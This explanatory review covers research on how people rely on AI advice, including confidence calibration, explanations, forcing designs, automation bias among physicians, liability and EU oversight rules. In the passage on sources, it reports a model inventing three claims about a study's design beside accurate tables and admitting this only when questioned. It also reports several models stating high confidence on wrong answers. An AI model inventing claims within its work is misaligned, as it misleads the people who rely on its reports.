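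Both of these models seem to do much worse on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and Scale AI reports each model's calibration error on it, based on the confidence the model states. The online encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces February 2026 figures that it credits to Scale AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 46% of the questions with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 34% with an error of 46. A model that is right less than half the time can have an error of 50 points only if it is close to certain about most of its answers. These figures are second-hand. The same article also reports an outside estimate that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, so some of the confident answers that were marked wrong may have been correct.

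*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports moderate calibration errors, averaging 12 to 13 points, for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 when filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point at its highest confidence level. Other models were badly overconfident at that level, where users are least likely to check the answers.

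In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had two models from 2026 answer 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Scores this uniform are almost no help in finding the 21 wrong answers. Fable 5's confidence varied more. It was right on 95% of the answers it rated at least 90% and on 65% of those it rated from 80% to 89%.

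This is weak evidence about the two models in general. Sánchez works at a company and was the only author, he used few questions, and his audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong. When six models searched a larger collection that included irrelevant documents, they stated a confidence of at least 80 on 72% of their wrong answers. After a provisional correction to the grading, the figure was about 50%.

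Confidence scores can be useful even when they are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unresolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. They then removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Some of this gap comes from the design, because selecting problems with high estimates favours those whose estimates are too high.

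The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and five (7%) of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71. With only nine successes, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0.5 to about 0.9, so the ranking could be very good or barely better than chance. If the true AUROC is close to 0.71, a mathematician could still use the ranking to decide which problems to give the model first.

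A stated confidence of 90% can therefore mean different things for different models and subjects. An organisation can correct the numbers by comparing them with results on its own past cases. If answers with a stated confidence of 98% are right 82% of the time, the organisation can show users 82% instead. But this correction doesn't make the scores any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If every answer had a score of 98%, they would all now show 82%, and users still wouldn't know which ones to check.

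### From the model's confidence to the user's

Even a good confidence score helps only if it reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. Participants saw a question and the model's answer with its explanation, but not the model's score, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 participants each judged 40 answers from one of three now-dated models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o).

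The models' internal scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the text did not convey most of the information in the models' scores. Participants also thought the answers were more accurate than they were.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated both problems. The researchers took similar numbers of questions from each level of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and participants had no reason to expect questions this hard. The wide spread of confidence also made it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones using the models' scores. Still, participants judged answers to the same questions and barely did better than chance at telling which were right.

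In the second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that matches the two on purpose. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

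In the multiple-choice versions, participants also gave their own final answers, but these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer, but most didn't know the subjects, so their replacements were no better. Across these experiments, when they replaced the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

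Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's 2020 paper, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had reported similar results with numerical scores. Confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI system from case to case but were not enough to make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. In the experiment on distorted photographs, by contrast, people were better than the AI on some images and could use its confidence bands.

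Wording also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Yona and colleagues propose that a model's wording should reflect how consistent its answers are. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Developers can test this by asking the question again, even if they don't know the right answer. However, a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can remove. These are the most dangerous errors for users, because the model's confident wording makes them look safe.

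### One score for the answer or one for each part

A long answer may combine a well-known fact with a doubtful inference, and a single confidence score hides the difference. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed scores help. They recruited 192 Americans without medical jobs, nearly all with degrees, and had them answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from a small version of GPT-4o, four right and four wrong, and could click links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

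The study compared four groups of 48 participants. The first saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The fourth saw the text with individual words shaded red, in darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

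| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

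None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI by about 6 points, almost equally when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so people relied on it more without getting better at choosing when to. The score for the whole answer appears to have made people worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but the differences between groups on this measure were not statistically significant. The evidence that shading increased agreement is also modest, because the effect was only just significant and the researchers compared many outcomes.

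Perhaps people saw mostly pale text and took it as a sign that the answer was sound. Word probabilities are also hard to interpret, because a model can split the probability between two synonyms, so that each gets a low probability even when the fact they express gets a high one. Some participants found that the shading helped them see where to check, and others called it visual noise.

The diagram of arguments affected checking instead. Participants clicked on a link in 32% of cases with the diagram and 56% with no uncertainty information, and they searched the web in 25% of cases rather than 34%. The size of the difference for links is uncertain, because the study's separate rates for right and wrong answers, 20% or less, don't fit an overall rate of 32%. Participants with the diagram also reported relying on the AI's answer more often, at 74% compared with 68%. Villavicencio and colleagues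 suggest that people treated studying the diagram as a form of checking and so checked less elsewhere. If so, they used the AI's description of its own uncertainty in place of independent evidence.

Seeing the diagram lowered participants' confidence in their own final answers by 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and seeing the single score lowered it by 0.16. Neither display had a detectable effect on their confidence in the AI's answers.

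The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in how they looked and how the scores were produced. The researchers defend this as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method. The quality of the scores is a bigger problem. The researchers balanced the eight answers by both correctness and level of uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common among the right answers as among the wrong ones, no display of it could have helped people tell them apart. The study is more informative about how people react to realistic, uncorrected scores than about what a good score could achieve.

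### Why explanations support wrong answers too

An explanation, unlike a score, gives reasons that the user can examine, and poor reasons might expose a poor answer. But a language model can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it generates the text that best fits that answer, and that training on human preferences favours long, detailed explanations because people like them. If the explanations for wrong answers look as good as those for right ones, they don't meet the first condition for a useful cue.

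Their second experiment supports this. It compared long explanations, short explanations, and a version that gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty. For GPT-3.5's multiple-choice answers, for example, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, apparently because they treated length as evidence that the answer was right. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

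In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an influential study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), participants worked on three tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In the more recent experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the effect of explanations also did not differ between right and wrong advice, which suggests that the problem persists.

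Interventions, including explanations, have had mixed effects on appropriate reliance. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect. This count doesn't account for the size or quality of the studies, but it rules out a general assumption that more information about a recommendation helps.

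### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues challenged pessimism about explanations with experiments in which highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in difficult mazes. They argue that people ignore explanations when using them takes as much effort as solving the problem.

The earlier model of effort shows why the same explanation can help in one task and make no difference in another. In that model's example, a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents, and solving a case alone earns 2 cents on average after effort. Catching a wrong answer from the AI therefore improves the person's result by 12 cents on average. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, a reliable check is worth 3.6 cents per case. An explanation that reduces the effort of checking from the equivalent of 4 cents to 3 leads the person to start checking. A reduction from 5 cents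 to 4 still leaves checking not worth the effort, and a reduction from 3 cents to 1 only saves effort for someone who was already checking.

This fits the maze results. It also implies that an explanation can stop working as the AI improves, because once errors are rare enough, even an easy check is no longer worth the effort to the person making it.

The most convincing explanations are those that only a correct answer can have. Khaitan and colleagues provided a proof of each of the nine solved conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so no one has to judge whether the model's reasoning sounds plausible. For some of the harder problems, though, the proofs assume certain geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't yet cover them.

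People must also judge whether the verified formal statement is the problem they wanted to solve. The model had produced two further "solutions" that were correct only because the list had left out conditions from the problems. The researchers noticed this and didn't count them. An automatic comparison of formal and ordinary statements had also found mistakes in two earlier drafts. An easy, reliable check on one part of an answer can therefore shift the risk of error to a part that still needs human judgement.

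Most advice has no such proof, but sources can serve a similar purpose. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which a model merely asserts, from a "receipt", which someone else can look up and verify. He reports that Fable 5, while helping him write his paper, presented accurate tables together with three unsupported claims about the study's design, with no noticeable change in tone. He found the problem by questioning inconsistencies in the model's description of the experiment. He then checked the original documents, and the model acknowledged that it had made the claims up. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates a risk of partial checking, because someone who verified the numbers might also have trusted the sentences beside them.

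Even broken or irrelevant links can be useful. Some participants in the medical experiment became suspicious after finding them in the AI's answers. Readers can easily detect a made-up source if they click on it, but the diagram of arguments seems to have made people less likely to click.

### Answering first and waiting

Another approach keeps the advice the same but changes when people see it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to interrupt quick decisions and make people think. A system may require people to give their own answer before it shows its advice, delay the advice, or show it only on request.

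In the effort model, requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice works because accepting the advice no longer saves them effort. Someone who is right 80% of the time may accept the answers of an AI that is right 70% of the time to avoid the 4 cents' worth of effort it takes to solve a case. Once they have solved it, they have no reason to prefer the AI's answer unless they think it is better. If they choose sensibly, their accuracy rises to at least 80%. But if they keep their own answers, their payoff after effort falls from 4 cents to 2 cents per case, so they have reason to dislike the requirement or to evade it by entering an arbitrary answer.

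A delay is a weaker measure because it doesn't require people to think. Thinking during the delay takes no extra time, since they have to wait anyway, but they can also spend the wait looking at their phones.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), an experiment with 199 participants. The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's recommendation and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking may need these designs most, but they benefited less than people who do.

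Later work has not removed these drawbacks. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Gaole He and others that took users through an AI's work step by step. This encouraged users to be more critical, but it took more mental effort and did not improve their performance. In the medical experiment, many participants chose to check the AI's answers, yet around a third of the final answers were still wrong, which suggests that people also need enough knowledge to judge what they find.

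Answering first may also cause underreliance, because people tend to discount advice that differs from an answer they have already given. In the example at the start of this section, the AI is right on 45 of the 50 questions where it states 90% confidence. A user who is right 70% of the time alone and keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements gets 40 right, five fewer than they would get with less effort by always accepting the AI's answer.

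Experiments on reliance rarely show how large these effects are, because most measure reliance by having people answer before they see the advice. Only four of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included a procedure that showed the advice from the start. People who consult an AI at work may therefore rely on it more than people in the laboratory do. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the advice. The second group would have no initial answers, so researchers would have to compare how often each group gave the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

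The added time is easier to estimate. A 30-second delay on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes. A system could reduce this by asking the user for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low. In the example, the user would give a first answer on 50 cases instead of 100, and could still reach 80 right answers by following the AI on the rest. This works only if the AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was at least 90 for every answer to the financial questions, so a rule that asked for a first answer below 90 would never have applied.

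## Doctors and other professionals deciding with AI advice

Most of the experiments so far used students or online workers who knew little about the subject and had little to lose. A radiologist has read thousands of scans, and missing a tumour can lead to a lawsuit. If knowledge and serious consequences calibrate reliance, professionals should be better than these participants at accepting good AI advice and rejecting bad advice.

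### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how doctors handle a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians saw the model's original recommendations, while the other half saw a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six cases' recommendations.

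Physicians with the real recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only three of the six cases were altered, but the scores cover all six, so if the errors did not lower scores in the unaltered cases, they lowered scores in the altered ones by about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

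The Pakistani trial had no comparison group without access to the model, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did have that comparison. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice in that study helped greatly, and wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group. Its 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from the model's errors, but it may have reduced their effect.

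### Good advice that doctors did not use

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving a first answer, they saw one from CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

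The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were both about 64%, so these doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The table shows the cases in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the sources | CORA right, physician wrong | CORA wrong, physician right |
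|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 121 cases; physician switched in 93 (77%) | 23 cases; physician kept own answer in 8 (35%) |
| None supports it | 50 cases; physician switched in 17 (34%) | 25 cases; physician kept own answer in 23 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA, physicians gave up their own answer in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and 65% of those where it was wrong. Their medical knowledge therefore did little to help them tell right advice from wrong once a citation looked convincing, although 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The ratings of the sources may also partly reflect the physicians' conclusions, because physicians CORA had already persuaded might read its sources generously.

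The same counts show that physicians lost more by ignoring CORA than by trusting it. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who always copied it would have done better than these physicians did with its help. Even when physicians disagreed with CORA and no source seemed to support it, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. Physicians had reason to doubt CORA more in these cases, since it was right in 84% of the disagreements where a source did seem to support it, but they acted on those doubts too often. CORA's advantage may be smaller with real patients, because the questions came from published tests that the underlying model may have seen in training.

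An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap. It gave some physicians access to a language model while others used only conventional resources. The 50 physicians were 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access had a tool to query rather than a finished recommendation for each case, so some may have asked it poor questions instead of rejecting good answers.

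In a later trial by Goh and others, physicians with GPT-4 did score higher on decisions about patient care, but they took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that these physicians did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

### How experience changes the response

The clearest comparison by experience level comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose the suggestions that the radiologists saw, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

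| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected radiologists only partly. The most experienced group still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures compare readings made with correct suggestions with those made with wrong ones, not with readings made without AI, so part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. The first ten suggestions were also all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and the 30% error rate afterwards is high for a product in clinical use.

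Inaccurate advice seems to do harm even without any special deference to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whatever its label.

Radiologists can also rely on AI too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues of how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

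Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and a shadow on the scan is four times as likely with the disease as without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 80%. If an AI system finds equally strong evidence in a separate blood test, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the chance to 94%. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the chance remains 80%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will be too confident whenever the AI agrees. Telling radiologists to give AI more weight would correct a tendency to underweight its advice but make this overconfidence worse.

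Rates of agreement with a wrong AI can exaggerate the harm it does. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. When the AI was wrong, 93 of their 120 diagnoses matched its answer, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The other 12 changed from right to wrong, compared with 477 that changed from wrong to right across all 5,264 diagnoses made with AI. Still, at most 26 diagnoses stayed right when the AI was wrong, so the pathologists' relative self-reliance was at most 68% (26 of 38), close to the figure for the dermatology physicians.

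Evidence from everyday practice is harder to interpret, because researchers often don't know the right answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists used an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Their disagreement with the tool fell sharply as they gained experience with it, then levelled off. They may have learned when it was reliable, or they may have stopped checking. They also accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones.

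*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in real clinics copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the classifier did about as well as chance. But if the chatbot usually wrote what a doctor would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if some doctors had copied it.

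### Knowing medicine and knowing where the AI fails

A doctor can reject wrong advice because they know the right answer or because they know the AI tends to fail on this kind of case. Professional experience mostly provides the first kind of knowledge. As the earlier table of disagreements showed, someone who is right 90% of the time should usually overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time, even if they know nothing about its weaknesses. So the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study may have resisted wrong suggestions simply because they were better at reading mammograms.

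This kind of protection weakens as AI systems improve. When the AI is 95% accurate, the same person should usually follow it. To do better than the AI, they would have to recognise the disagreements in which it is wrong, and knowing more medicine in general may not help them do that.

Professionals can learn something about how an AI system behaves. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), radiologists predicted whether an AI would find a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in each image. They were right on six of eight images on average, compared with four expected from guessing, and they were not just assuming that the AI would agree with them. However, radiologists who can predict the AI's answer still need to know whether it is correct.

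*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* comes closer to testing whether it helps to know where an AI fails. It reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The design was much like that of the trial in Pakistan, with six cases and serious errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

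The group that also saw a rating for each recommendation and a general accuracy figure scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers did not test the two separately, but the ratings are the more likely cause. The accuracy figure described an unaltered model, but the researchers had planted errors in half of the answers, so physicians who took the figure literally would have trusted the advice too much.

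The ratings may also work less well on mistakes an AI makes on its own. The researchers planted the errors they tested, and other models could probably recognise many of them. Models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake, so the light would be green even though the advice was wrong.

### How liability can push either way

Liability differs from paying people for accuracy because it depends on whether the patient is harmed and how a court judges the decision. A doctor who makes a poor choice faces no claim if the patient recovers. If the patient is harmed, jurors consider the AI's recommendation already knowing whether it was right. The doctor may want a decision that is easy to defend as well as likely to be correct.

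American malpractice law mainly protects doctors who provide standard care. Nicholson Price and colleagues explained what this means for medical AI in a 2019 *JAMA* article. According to HealthExec's summary, if a patient is harmed, the doctor faces a greater legal risk for having rejected an AI's recommendation of standard care or accepted its recommendation of non-standard care. MedTech Dive reports that the article also warns that doctors may use AI only to confirm what they had already decided. Patients would then lose the benefit of a system that was better than their doctor.

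Dai and Singh (2021), in *AI on Call*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. If doctors depart from an AI's advice and the patient is harmed, having consulted the AI may count against them. In the model, doctors therefore overuse AI where they expect it to agree with them, as Dai explains in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023). One would instead expect them to consult it when they are least sure. Their reliance looks excellent because they rarely disagree with the AI, but the AI seldom changes their decisions. The model is a theory of what doctors would do under these incentives and includes no experiment.

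Potential jurors may judge doctors who follow AI advice less harshly than lawyers expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2020), Tobia and colleagues had 2,000 American adults each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard care and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. Accepting a recommendation of standard care reduced the doctor's perceived liability. But Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who rejected non-standard advice and provided standard care were not similarly protected. Participants seem to have considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI.

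A radiologist faces much greater legal risk after missing something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. This fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

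These figures give radiologists a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even if they think it is a false alarm, and less reason to look again at a scan that it calls normal. They can do both without judging whether the AI is right in the particular case. But the lawsuits in the study concerned only missed findings, so they do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who gave a harmful treatment because of a false alarm. Liability also can't fully explain behaviour in practice, since the radiologists looking for blood clots accepted negative results more readily than positive ones.

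Hospitals and courts can change these incentives without changing the AI. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the system's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. A follow-up with 282 participants varied how the radiologist had used the AI (AJMC, 2026), and *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports that this also affected blame. Such changes could make it safer for a doctor to overrule the AI, but overruling it helps patients only when the AI is wrong.

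### Telling people that they are responsible

The mock trials measured jurors' opinions rather than doctors' decisions. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answers if they differed from the AI's. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility for the result, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group received a reminder of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers call dynamic responsibility. A control group read no statement about responsibility.

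| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Equal responsibility made physicians' confidence match their accuracy less well and may have lowered their accuracy, though not by a statistically significant amount. Only the reminder at the point of disagreement improved accuracy, with a confidence interval of 4 to 21 percentage points.

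The physicians' first answers were about equally accurate in all groups. Physicians with equal responsibility and those with the reminder changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the other groups, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points. This suggests that the reminder helped physicians judge when to change their diagnoses. However, Liu and Wu compared overall rates of change, not separate rates for right and wrong advice, and each group had only 24 people.

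The confidence results also need caution. Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between a physician's confidence and a score of 1 for a right diagnosis or 0 for a wrong one. If they calculated it case by case, an average gap of 0.040 would mean physicians were nearly certain of almost every right answer and had almost no confidence in the wrong ones. The figures make more sense as the difference between a physician's average confidence and average accuracy. That difference would show overconfidence, but not whether physicians were more confident when they were right.

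The physicians were also only told on a screen that they were responsible, and they could not be sued over an invented patient. The null result for full responsibility is therefore weak evidence about real liability. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the reminder might lose its effect with repetition.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a recruitment experiment, *Check the box!*. They asked 93 people, 90% of them students, to act as human resources professionals. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants with help from a dashboard that scored their suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one for each job, but participants could discover this only by opening the more detailed pages.

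Some participants read that European data protection law made them responsible for verifying the assessments, and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. They checked no more than a group that received only basic instructions. Others read that similar systems sometimes made errors and that checking was essential, and they checked more. Giving people a reason to look for a particular problem may be more useful than giving them a vague duty.

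Research on older forms of automation is divided. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which airline-type cockpit automation created opportunities for error. Making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This does not show that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

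Skitka and others found in 2000 that people made better decisions when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified friendly and enemy forces with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students the researchers had not held accountable.

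Accountability might work better when people know whom they must satisfy and what that person will ask about, but knowing this could also bias them. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, considers managers whose financial reports others will examine. These managers might rely on an algorithm because their audience sees it as objective, or distrust it because scrutiny makes its known errors more prominent. In the first case, they would be using the algorithm to justify a decision, whether or not it gave the better advice.

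### The legal duty to be aware of overreliance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This applies in particular to systems that give recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or override its output.

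The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

None of these experiments shows that awareness alone makes professionals better at choosing when to follow AI. The warning in the recruitment study comes closest to testing this. It led people to check more and to rate their own decisions more highly, and people who checked more chose better applicants. But that last result is a correlation, and the warning told people to check as well as making them aware. Nearly all of the participants were students.

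The Pakistani physicians had far more preparation than a warning, but planted errors still lowered their scores. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they receive training in AI. That could be true even if training doesn't help them detect errors, because trained doctors may ask better questions or use good answers more often. To find out whether training helps doctors detect errors, researchers would have to randomly assign them to training or no training and compare how often each group accepted right and wrong advice.
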